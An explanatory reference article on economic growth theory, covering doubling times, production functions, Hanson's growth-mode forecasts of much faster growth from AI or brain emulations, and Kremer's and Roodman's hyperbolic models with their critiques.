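# Economic growth modes and the prospect of much faster doubling times from emulations or AI

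## Growth rates, doubling times and production functions

Economic growth is the rise in the value of what people produce. The usual global measure is world product, the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services produced in a year. It equals population times average income, so growth in either can double it. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) put world product at $74 trillion in 2019 (in 1990 dollars), twice its level in 2000. A doubling within twenty years is ordinary now, but it would have taken many centuries in the ancient world, and the earliest doublings surely took millennia.

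The economist Robin Hanson reads economic history as a series of growth modes, each far faster than the one before, and has argued that machines able to replace workers could start another. The machines might be AI systems or brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains, detailed enough to do those people's mental work. For the economy's doubling time to fall to a year, a month or even less, the machines would have to take over nearly everything that production now needs people for, and an economy of such machines would have to be able to build a copy of itself in roughly that time.

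### Doubling times

If output grows at a constant continuous rate g, it doubles every ln 2 / g years, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Statisticians report growth over a whole year, and the equivalent continuous rate is the natural logarithm of one plus that rate. Growth of 3% a year is a continuous rate of ln 1.03, or 0.0296, so output doubles in 23 years. At 10% a year it doubles in 7.3 years, and at 30% in 2.6.

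An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times larger after a year, and one that doubled every week would be 4.5 quadrillion times larger. Growth at either rate would have to stop or slow greatly within a few years at most.

An economy that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time, while one that grows hyperbolically doubles faster each time because its growth rate rises with its size. For example, if both economies take 20 years to double the first time, and each later doubling of the hyperbolic economy takes half as long as the one before, its next two doublings take 10 and 5 years, while those of the exponential economy still take 20 years each.

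| Output, compared with the start | Exponential: length of this doubling | Exponential: years since the start | Hyperbolic: length of this doubling | Hyperbolic: years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 20 years | 20 | 20 years | 20 |
| 4 times | 20 years | 40 | 10 years | 30 |
| 8 times | 20 years | 60 | 5 years | 35 |
| 16 times | 20 years | 80 | 2.5 years | 37.5 |
| 32 times | 20 years | 100 | 15 months | 38.75 |
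| 1,024 times | 20 years | 200 | 2 weeks | 39.96 |

The last column never exceeds 40. Infinitely many doublings occur before that date, so the equation reaches infinity there. According to *A Simple Growth Function* (2013), a post on the mathematics blog ThatsMaths, each doubling of the human population during the second millennium also took half as long as the previous one.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, write hyperbolic growth as dY/dt ∝ Y^c, where Y is output and c is greater than one. (With c equal to one, growth is exponential.) The halving of doubling times in the table requires c = 2, but output would also reach infinity in a finite time with much weaker feedback. With c = 1.3, each doubling takes about 81% as long as the last, and an economy whose first doubling took 20 years would reach infinite output after about 107 years.

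Economists who use these equations know that real output can't be infinite. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the theory for readers outside economics, Trammell and Korinek (2020) treat growth towards infinite output at a finite date as a benchmark that the economy might track for a while, until land, energy or another scarce resource limits it. They distinguish this from a milder acceleration, in which the growth rate rises forever but output remains finite at every date.

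If economic growth is exponential, its doubling time is constant, so monthly doublings would require a jump to a new growth rate, and that jump would need explaining. Under hyperbolic growth, doubling times shrink as the economy grows, so monthly doublings would follow yearly ones unless some limit intervened first.

### Explosive growth and the 30% line

Much of the recent literature is about a less extreme possibility, "explosive growth". Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defined it as growth of world product of 30% a year, ten times the average since 1900. He illustrated this with electrification, which took Britain and the United States seventy years, from 1880 to 1950, and would have taken seven at ten times the pace. Erdil and Besiroglu tightened the definition by requiring world product to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier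 year, which rules out a quick rebound from a war or a pandemic.

The 30% threshold is a convention, since nothing in economic theory changes at that rate. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, used a range of 20 to 30% for much the same idea. The threshold is useful because it is far above any growth rate the world economy has reached, but it is also far below the rates Hanson discusses. Doubling every month means a continuous growth rate of about 8.3 per year, more than thirty times the continuous equivalent of 30% annual growth, so someone could accept every argument for explosive growth and still think monthly doublings absurd.

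### Production functions

To explain growth, economists usually begin with a production function, a formula that relates quantities of inputs to the quantity of output. The standard version comes from Solow's 1956 paper *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*. It has two inputs, capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labour L, so output is Y = F(K, L). People consume part of the output and invest the rest, which becomes new capital.

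Solow assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. The usual argument for this assumption is that a second copy of every factory, staffed by a second copy of the workforce, would produce as much as the first.

Increasing one input alone raises output much less. Davidson imagines handing out a billion top-quality laptops to the workers who would gain most from them, then another billion, and so on. Output rises at first, but after ten billion laptops, another billion makes little difference because a laptop needs someone to use it. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it is compatible with constant returns to scale.

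In competitive markets, a production function also determines how much workers and owners of capital are paid. An employer will pay for one more worker up to the extra output that the worker adds, which economists call the marginal product of labour, and the same applies to capital. Under constant returns, these payments add up to total output, so they divide it into a labour share and a capital share. Trammell and Korinek put the capital share in developed countries at about a third, roughly constant over the long run.

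Output also grows for reasons other than increases in capital and labour. Economists represent these with a multiplier A in front of the formula, called total factor productivity (TFP). They measure TFP growth as a residual, the part of output growth that the inputs don't account for. Suppose capital grows by 3% a year, labour by 1% and output by 3%. With shares of one third for capital and two thirds for labour, the inputs account for 1 + 0.67 = 1.67 points of growth, and TFP growth accounts for the remaining 1.33. Most economists interpret the residual as better technology and organisation, though it also includes errors in measuring the inputs.

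Any number of factories can use the same design at once. A second copy of the economy would need its own machines and workers, but it could use the same technology. Doubling capital and labour doubles output even if technology (A) stays the same, and doubling A as well quadruples it. Production therefore has increasing returns when technology grows along with capital and labour.

### Two formulas and one parameter

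The best-known production function is the Cobb-Douglas form,

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where α is capital's share of income. With α at one third, doubling the capital stock raises output by 26%. So does the next doubling, but that one takes twice as many machines. The formula also fixes the shares for good, whatever happens to technology or to the quantity of machines. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, count this as a defect, since the labour share has declined across advanced economies since the 1980s.

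The constant-elasticity-of-substitution form, or CES, loosens this:

Y = A × [α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

In *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, Biddle (2020) traces the function's introduction to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow, although Solow had already written down a family of functions of this shape in 1956. The new parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution, which John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced independently in 1932 and 1933, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using a machine, employers will raise the number of machines per worker by σ%.

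When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below one, the two inputs are complements. In the extreme case of σ = 0, a surplus of one input is worthless, as with left and right shoes. When σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and they become interchangeable as σ goes to infinity. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give self-checkout machines and cashiers as an example of close substitutes, and pilots and autopilots as an example of complements. When σ is exactly one, the CES formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

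An example shows how much σ matters. Suppose A, K and L all start at 1 and α is one third, so that output starts at 1 and capital earns a third of it. Capital then grows 100-fold while labour stays fixed.

With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1 / (1/300 + 2/3) = 1.49. With σ = 1, output is the cube root of 100, or 4.64. With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (10/3 + 2/3)² = 16.

| σ | Output with 100 times the capital | Capital's share of income at that point | Output with 10,000 times the capital |
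|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.5% | 1.50 |
| 1 | 4.64 | 33% | 21.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 83% | 1,156 |

In the top row, a hundredfold increase in machinery raises output by 49%, and another hundredfold increase adds almost nothing, because the fixed number of workers limits output to 1.5. Capital becomes so abundant that its owners earn next to nothing from it. With σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but each percentage point of output growth requires three percentage points of capital growth, so investment alone can't keep output growing at a steady rate.

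With σ = 2, output per machine still falls as machines multiply, but it levels off at one ninth of its starting value. Investing a constant fraction of output therefore adds at least a fixed percentage to the capital stock every year. If that percentage exceeds the rate at which machines wear out, the economy can grow forever without better technology or more workers. Machines could even produce something with no workers at all, which is impossible in the other two rows.

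This is why much of the argument about AI and growth is about whether σ is above one. Economists' estimates from past data mostly put it at or below one. Even a σ above one does not by itself make growth fast. If a year's output in the σ = 2 economy starts at a third of the value of the capital stock, and people invest a quarter of output, growth from capital alone eventually settles at 0.9% a year, before subtracting depreciation. That is slower than the world economy grows now. Fast growth requires machines that replace workers well and are cheap compared with what they produce.

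### Inputs that output can buy

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people can always invest more. Labour today mostly isn't, because richer countries have tended to have fewer children. Solow likewise assumed that the workforce grows at a rate fixed from outside the model, and he remarked in a footnote that "capital cannot be used to produce labor". In his Cobb-Douglas case, saving more therefore makes people richer but can't permanently raise the growth rate. As capital grows relative to the workforce, each addition yields less, and without technical progress output ends up growing only as fast as the workforce.

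Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes labour as the bottleneck of the industrial age, as land was in the age before, and argues that sufficiently capable AI and robots would remove it by making labour reproducible. In the laptop example, the factory could then produce workers to use the laptops as well as the laptops themselves. Doubling the machines would double the effective workforce, so diminishing returns to capital, which come entirely from the shortage of people, would disappear.

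*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a later version of the survey, gives the simplest formula for such an economy. If machines and people are perfect substitutes, K machines and L workers produce a yearly output of Y = m × K + b × L, where m is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year and b is a worker's yearly output. Once machines do most of the work, people's contribution hardly matters, and an economy that puts a fraction s of its output into new machines grows at a continuous rate of about s × m, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 / (s × m) years.

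If we ignore wear and tear, growth of 30% a year with a quarter of output invested requires a machine to produce its own cost in a little under a year. Even with all output reinvested, this copying time can be no longer than about 17 months for output to double every year, or 44 days for it to double every month. Those 44 days have to be enough to copy everything the machine depends on as well, including the chip plants, power stations and mines.

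As long as m stays constant, this economy grows as in the exponential columns of the first table, however short its doubling time. If the machines also do research that raises m, growth speeds up. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double in number one year and triple the next.

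## Fitting economic history as a sequence of growth modes

No economy of self-copying machines has ever existed, so the case for expecting a sudden jump in growth has to start with past growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) argued that growth has jumped at least twice before, by a factor of more than a hundred each time, and asked what would follow if it jumped again. Roodman credits him as the first to study economic output, not just population, over such a long span.

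### Two million years of output

Nobody recorded world product before modern times, so Hanson relied mostly on a reconstruction by the economic historian Brad De Long. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long 1998) multiplies estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. Income figures existed only back to 1820. De Long found that between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He assumed that the same relation held in earlier centuries, when most people lived near subsistence, and estimated incomes from population growth. His output figures for the years before 1820 are therefore calculated from population figures.

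De Long also allowed for new kinds of goods. About three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on things that did not exist in 1800, so he added a further fourfold rise in income since that date, "somewhat arbitrarily", as he put it. In this series, which he preferred and Hanson used, output grew at a continuous rate of 4.6% a year from 1950 to 2000 and doubled every 15 years. He also published a series without this adjustment, in which output grew at 3.9% a year over the same period and doubled about every 18 years.

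For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's figures, which came from a single 1960 source, with two newer estimates based largely on genetic evidence: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and about half a million at a date he set at 750,000 BC. Together with the figure of four million people in 10,000 BC, these estimates determine the growth rate for the whole hunting era. Growing from ten thousand to four million takes 8.6 doublings, which over two million years is one doubling every 230,000 years. The estimates don't establish that growth was steady in between, and the geneticists whose work he used had concluded only that they could not reject exponential growth.

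The finished series has 54 points. At most five are older than 5000 BC, and more than a quarter fall after 1900.

### Two ways to combine exponentials

Hanson first modelled world product as a sum of exponential terms, each with its own constant growth rate. Such a sum behaves much like its largest term. A fast-growing term can stay negligible for millennia and then overtake the rest, after which the whole economy grows at about that term's rate.

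Four terms fitted well. Their doubling times were 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years, and the last three became the largest term in 4700 BC, 1730 and 1903. The average error was 1.8%, against 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. (The percentages presumably refer to the logarithm of output, which is what he fitted. De Long's series falls by 19% between 1100 and 1300, and no sum of growing terms can follow a fall like that.)

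The term with the 58-year doubling time bothered Hanson, because it matched no recognisable way of life. It seemed to be there only because the shift from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum allows. He therefore replaced the sum with a more flexible combination of two terms x and y:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

With a = 1 this is the ordinary sum. As a rises, the combination gets closer to the larger term, so the switch from one mode to the next gets sharper. As a falls towards zero, the switch takes longer. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y, with weights proportional to x^a and y^a. Three terms combined in this way, with a separate power for each transition, had an average error of 1.7%. This was a slightly better fit than the sum of four terms, with the same number of free parameters (eight). Hanson preferred the three-term version.

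| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of output due to the mode | Transition power a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 (of brain size) | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

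The first row describes the largest animal brains, not an economy. Hanson included it as the process that had to finish before a human economy could begin.

The two powers produce transitions of very different speeds. With a = 2.4, farming's weight in the growth rate rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three of farming's doubling times. With a = 0.094, the same rise for industry takes about 430 years, or 68 of its doubling times. A plain sum would complete that rise in 40 years, which is why the first model needed an extra term. The slow transition also explains the odd date in the last row. In the preferred fit, the industrial revolution began to show around 1800 and was only half complete in 2020.

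These powers describe how whole modes of growth combine, each mode already containing its own workers, land and tools. The formula has the same shape as the CES production function, but the powers differ from that function's elasticity of substitution, σ, and don't measure how well a machine replaces a worker. Hanson calls two modes complements when a is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1, whereas inputs in the production function count as substitutes once the corresponding exponent, ρ, is above zero. Because ρ is below 1 for every possible σ, farming's power of 2.4 has no equivalent in the production function.

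Hanson interprets the start of a new growth mode as a rare kind of change. In his view, the world economy has seen thousands of large changes, but only a handful mattered for its long-run growth rate. Most fast-growing activities slow down as the size of the surrounding economy limits them. Very rarely, one keeps its pace and transforms the rest of the economy. If so, a new mode should be visible long before it dominates, as a small part of the old economy that already grows at the future rate. Hanson found a candidate in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product took about a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that what was new about industry was the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists.

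### From past jumps to the next one

Hanson forecast the next transition by assuming it would resemble previous ones in how many times faster growth becomes and how much the economy grows before the jump. He treated each past value as one sample of what the next value might be.

Industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days. Dividing that by the speed-up factors of 152, 246 and 144 gives doubling times of 15, 9 and 16 days, which he reported as 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

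The four-term sum gives a far wider range because it starts from a 15-year doubling time and includes the two smaller speed-ups, into and out of the 58-year mode.

| What repeats from earlier modes | Sum of four exponentials | CES combination of three |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up: next doubling time | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| Doublings of world product: date of next transition | 1963, 2032 or 2066 (2162 from brain growth) | 1976 or 1996 (2072 from brain growth) |
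| Doublings of the mode's own term while it dominates: date of next transition | – | 2067 or 2075 (2120 from brain growth) |

These doubling times range from nine days to four years, a factor of about 160, even though they all come from the same 54 data points. A four-year doubling time would be a large change, but ordinary explosive-growth models can produce it, whereas they can't produce one of nine days. The choice between the two depends on an 8.5% reduction in squared error and on Hanson's view that the 58-year mode was an artefact.

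As Hanson changed models, his estimates of the next doubling time became shorter and his claims about its likelihood more modest. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a June mailing-list announcement, gave a range of one month to four years. By the spring of 2000 he had narrowed the range to weeks, and he wrote that the world "will likely see" the change within a century. He replaced that version in October 2000. In an abstract that appears to belong to the replacement, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he put the doubling time in "days, not years" but wrote that the history only "weakly suggests" it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, quotes a later text in *A note on historical economic growth*, in which "will likely see" has become "could see".

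Hanson calculated that if a new growth mode had a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and a transition as gradual as the industrial one, and first became noticeable in 2041, then by 2047 it would have multiplied output by more than all the growth since two million BC. But he thought the economy would reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most. Even a slow new mode, doubling every two years, would end after forty years if it lasted for twenty doublings.

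He restated the forecast for engineers in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. There the past speed-ups are 60-fold and 250-fold, the economy now doubles in about 15 years, and the next doubling time is "from a week to a month". Those numbers do not fit together. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks and three months. To get from a week to roughly a month, one has to start from the 6.3 years of the CES fit, a growth rate that the world economy has never reached. (The article opened with Hanson saying that he expected such a change. Hanson wrote afterwards that this was too bold, and that his last draft had said it "may" come.)

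### Growth since the paper

The preferred fit implies a growth rate for 2020 that can now be checked. If farming and industry had equal weight that year, the growth rate should have been halfway between theirs. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years corresponds to 11.0% growth a year and farming's 909 years to less than 0.1%, so the average is about 5.5%. The comparison that follows is this reference's own, not Hanson's.

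The pandemic makes 2020 a poor test, so longer periods are better. The doubling from 2000 to 2019 in Roodman's figures works out at 3.6% a year. An online essay, *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, puts the most recent doubling between 1997 and 2021, or 2.9% a year, and an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, gives a doubling time of 20 to 25 years. None of these figures includes De Long's allowance for new goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. The table adds this allowance to the highest figure, 3.6%, which is the most favourable to the model.

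| Period | CES fit | Sum of four exponentials | Actual growth, with new goods | Actual growth, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1975 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| 1975–2000 | 4.6% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 2000–2019 | 5.2% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 3.6% |

The CES fit misses by nearly one percentage point in the last period, even after the allowance. It also gets the direction of change wrong, because it implies a transition that is only half complete, with growth rising throughout the table and reaching 7.7% by 2100. Actual growth was fastest in the first period. The slowdown was already in De Long's data when Hanson fitted the curve, but a one-point change in growth over a few decades barely affects a least-squares fit to logarithms across two million years.

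A defender of the fit could move the midpoint of the transition to 2060. With everything else unchanged, the fit then gives 4.2% growth for 2000–2019, which is about right, but 3.0% for 1950–1975, when the economy actually grew at 5.2%.

The four-term sum does better, with an error of only 0.2 points in the last period if one accepts the new-goods adjustment. This counts against the two-week forecast, because the four-term sum's next doubling time could be as long as four years. Nineteen years is a short test, and it can't rule out a long industrial transition that has stalled for other reasons. The 6.3-year doubling time was always an extrapolation, since output never grew faster than 5.7% a year, a doubling time of twelve years, between any two dates in De Long's series. Keeping the three-mode history but replacing 6.3 years with the observed 15 gives a next doubling time of between three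 weeks and three months.

### How much two or three transitions can show

That range still depends on assuming that the next speed-up will resemble the previous ones. There have been two economic transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson counts the step from brain growth to hunting as a third, though he concedes that brain size is not directly comparable with world product.

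A rough calculation, again not Hanson's, shows how much depends on the third. Suppose the number of times the doubling time halves at each transition is drawn from a bell curve. The two economic transitions in the CES fit had 7.9 and 7.2 halvings. With only two draws, the standard 95% interval for the next one runs from just below zero to about 15 halvings, which puts the next doubling time between seven years and under two hours. If brains count as a third draw, with 7.3 halvings, the interval for the doubling time narrows to between half a week and seven weeks. Nearly all the precision therefore comes from comparing the growth of brains over hundreds of millions of years with the growth of a human population. Even the narrower interval leaves out any error in the fitted doubling times.

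Long-run population estimates are far from exact, and the oldest are the worst. De Long noted that they mostly agree with each other, but warned that this does not make them correct. He mentioned one exception, a source that puts the population around 5000 BC at eight times the usual figure. Hanson's model switches from hunting to farming at that same date. Historians' doubts about ancient population figures extend well beyond this case and affect every model of growth over such a period.

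The date of the next transition is even less certain than the speed of growth after it. Assuming that output grows by as much as it did in earlier modes gave 1976 and 1996, which had passed before Hanson finished the paper. Counting the doublings of each mode's own term instead gave 2067 and 2075. The data do not favour either count. The first rule would also have put the industrial transition about 1,200 years later than the fit does, if farming had been assumed to last for as many doublings of output as hunting. In 2008 Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that by this measure we already seem overdue, but the missed dates could equally mean that the regularity has broken.

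Hanson tested his models by refitting them to data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much world product would grow over the following century. The four-term sum predicted growth by a factor of 35, compared with an actual factor of 37 in De Long's preferred series. The CES fit predicted a factor of only 22, mainly because it put the industrial transition in 2060, but its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of timing.

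The result for the four-term sum is impressive, but the test was easier than forecasting the next mode, because the twentieth century contained no jump to a new mode. The models only had to continue a process already visible in the data. Forecasting the next mode is more like trying to predict industry from what was known in 1700. Someone then who knew the two earlier speed-ups, of 152 and 246 times, would have predicted a doubling time of four to six years. This is close to the 6.3 years of the CES fit, and a third to a half as long as the shortest doubling that has occurred.

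Roodman raises a more technical problem in a long comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. Any curve will fit any history if the modeller allows an error term to absorb the difference. To tell a good model from a bad one, the modeller has to state how the errors should behave, usually by assuming they are independent of each other, and then check whether they do. Hanson did not do this. He did report that his main errors looked like waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which is the kind of pattern this check is meant to detect. The waves may reflect plagues and the fall of empires, or they may mean that the farming era was never a single exponential. Roodman still finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and his own smooth model had trouble accounting for how large the economy was by 1820.

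### Why growth would jump

The deeper objection is that a pattern without a cause gives little reason to expect a repetition. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*, proposed imagining plausible alternative histories and asking whether the forecast still makes sense. A different climate, or more animals suitable for domestication, could have brought farming much earlier or later. That would change Hanson's inputs, and so his forecast, but it would not make a human brain easier or harder to copy. A commenter replied that the forecast is too loose for this to matter much, and on timing the reply is fair. Starting industry two thousand years earlier removes about two doublings from the farming era, and two doublings of an industrial economy take only a few decades. Armstrong's point is harder to answer for the speed-up, because it is unclear why the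 effect of ploughs on the growth rate should be evidence about the effect of computers.

Karnofsky considers the extrapolation a reasonable best guess, but agrees in *A note on historical economic growth* that there are no very strong reasons for growth modes to follow any particular pattern.

In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson looked to archaeology for support. He argued that growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was at nearly full speed 5,000 years ago, and he welcomed finds that suggested early and gradual origins for spears and settled villages. The finds may well count against a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago, but they don't support his 2000 model, because the blog post assumes that the farming transition was about as smooth as the industrial one, while the CES fit made it much sharper. Giving the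 farming transition the industrial transition's power of 0.094 would lengthen it from 2,400 years to about 60,000.

Hanson's more important reply is about causes, and in another post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he suggests that a new mode begins when a powerful feedback loop is unblocked. Such loops must be very rare, since people can imagine millions of them but history shows perhaps five jumps, even counting the growth of genomes and brains. His candidate for the next one is making workers, or machines that do their jobs, in factories. This argument doesn't depend on what happened in 5000 BC, and it needs a model of production more than a longer time series.

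The 1998 paper already contained a simpler idea, that each mode needs an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. Farming could not spread among a few thousand people, and industry could not start in a world of scattered villages. In a variant, the chance of discovering the next mode in any year is proportional to the size of the economy. This variant also gives a reason, which Hanson did not draw out, for modes to contain similar numbers of doublings. When output grows at a rate g, the total produced during a mode is roughly Y/g, where Y is output at the end. If each mode lasts until people have produced about the same total, Y has to rise in proportion to g. A mode that grows 246 times faster than the one before, as farming did, should then last until output is 246 times larger, which takes 7.9 doublings. The fitted figure is 7.6. The match is loose, however, because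 industry should last for 7.2 doublings and has already had more than nine.

The variant doesn't explain why each new mode should be a hundred or more times faster than the last. Hanson still takes that figure from the historical record. The variant also implies, though he did not stress it, that if the economy must grow in proportion to the speed of each mode before the next can start, growth rates rise in step with output over the long run. A smooth curve through the steps would show hyperbolic growth.

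## The rival account: population and ideas speeding each other up

A theory older than Hanson's paper produces such a curve. More people have more ideas, better ideas yield more food, and more food keeps more people alive. If each cycle takes less time than the last, growth speeds up on its own, and the farming and industrial revolutions are bumps on a single curve. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this idea into an economic model and tested it on a million years of population estimates.

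### From more people to faster growth

Kremer starts with a production function in which the amount of land is fixed. Setting land to 1, output is

Y = A × p^α,

where A is technology, p is population and α is less than one. Output per person is A × p^(α−1), which falls as population rises because more people share the same land.

His next assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until food runs short. Above some level of income per person, ȳ, population rises, and below it population falls. Kremer assumes that this adjustment is immediate, so that income always equals ȳ and technology alone determines how many people there are:

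p = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).

With α at two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology raises population by 3%.

Finally, each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Ten times as many people therefore produce ten times as many inventions, and technology grows at a rate of g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Combining this with the previous formula gives

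growth rate of population = g × p / (1−α).

The growth rate doubles whenever population doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Income per person stays at ȳ, so output grows at the same rate as population.

The economist Charles Jones objected that new ideas may become harder to find as technology advances. The model can allow for this by dividing the growth rate of technology by A^β, where a larger β means ideas get harder to find faster. Population growth is then proportional to p raised to the power 1 − (land's share of income × β). If β is 1 and land's share is one third, the power is two thirds. Growth is still hyperbolic but accelerates more gradually.

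### Kremer's two tests

Kremer first compared the growth rate of world population with its size, using 37 estimates that begin in one million BC. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points faster, and the fitted line passed close to the origin, as the model requires. If this relationship held, a population of one billion would become infinite in about 190 years. World population passed one billion in the early nineteenth century.

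He argued that the acceleration began long before industry. In his figures, population grew by less than 0.001% a year before farming, by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. He also pointed out that random errors in the estimates would tend to hide the pattern. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so a small population seems to go with rapid growth.

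The second test used regions that lost contact when rising seas flooded the land bridges at the end of the ice age. If all of them began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced further by 1500.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
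| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars but lagged behind the Old World, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

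Those odds assume that a large landmass has no other advantage. But it also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on invention. The model also fits the densities themselves less well than their order. When Kremer set the strength of the feedback to match the Old World, the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the figure in the table. The feedback also had to be about six times stronger than in his first test.

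### The doomsday equation

An earlier group had found the same relation between population and growth without any economic theory. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an equation in *Science* in which population is inversely proportional to the time left before a fixed date. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. In the equation, population doubles each time half the remaining years pass and becomes infinite on November 13, 2026. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen.

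The equation predicted population well for a surprisingly long time. Willms notes that in 1994, halfway to the date, population was still above the prediction. It then fell far below, reaching about 7 billion in 2010, when the equation gave about 11 billion.

### Roodman's odds of infinity

World product kept up with its own long-run curve better than population did, because incomes rose as population growth slowed. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, therefore applied the hyperbolic idea to output and added chance. In his model, growth at each moment is roughly

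growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + a random shock,

where s is the strength of the feedback and δ is a constant, usually negative, for whatever decays. Growth is exponential on average if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero, and B = 1 corresponds to Kremer's simplest case. The shocks carry forward, so a plague or an early invention can shift everything after it by centuries.

Roodman's preferred fit, to data from 10,000 BC to 2019, gave B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the one before. Starting from 2019 output, the model reaches infinity at a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and has about a 1 in 10^69 chance of never reaching it.

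That tiny number measures only chance within the model and leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong, for which Roodman found plenty of evidence. He refitted the model using only the data before each date, then checked where the next figure fell in the range it predicted. If the model were correct, the figures would be spread evenly across the predicted ranges. Instead, the industrial revolution was more sudden than the model predicted, with output above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913. Recent growth has been slower than predicted, and all four figures since 1990 were low.

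Recent growth has been slower than the model predicted, which makes the projected date of infinity much later. On a hyperbolic curve, the time left before infinity is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate, if one ignores decay and shocks. Infinity in 2047 therefore implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth since 2000 averaged 3.6%. With the same B, that rate gives a date around 2069.

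The result also depends on the choice of data. Fitting the model to population alone gave 2175, and fitting it to De Long's output series, which ends in 2000, gave 2022. When Roodman included estimates back to one million BC, the model gave humanity a 98% chance of never taking off.

Roodman does not expect infinite output either, partly because real inventions take time to spread. In one simulation he added a natural resource that economic activity uses up, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest and could either grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or shrink.

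### Why growth stopped accelerating

Kremer's own model offers a reason for the slowdown. Population can't adjust to technology at once, because people take time to have and raise children. As technology improved faster, population growth fell behind and incomes rose above subsistence. At low incomes, extra income meant more surviving children. At higher incomes, people had fewer children, partly because they spent longer in education and because raising children meant giving up more in wages.

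Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Roodman cites UN figures showing that average births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Economic growth continued, but extra output no longer produced extra people who might become researchers.

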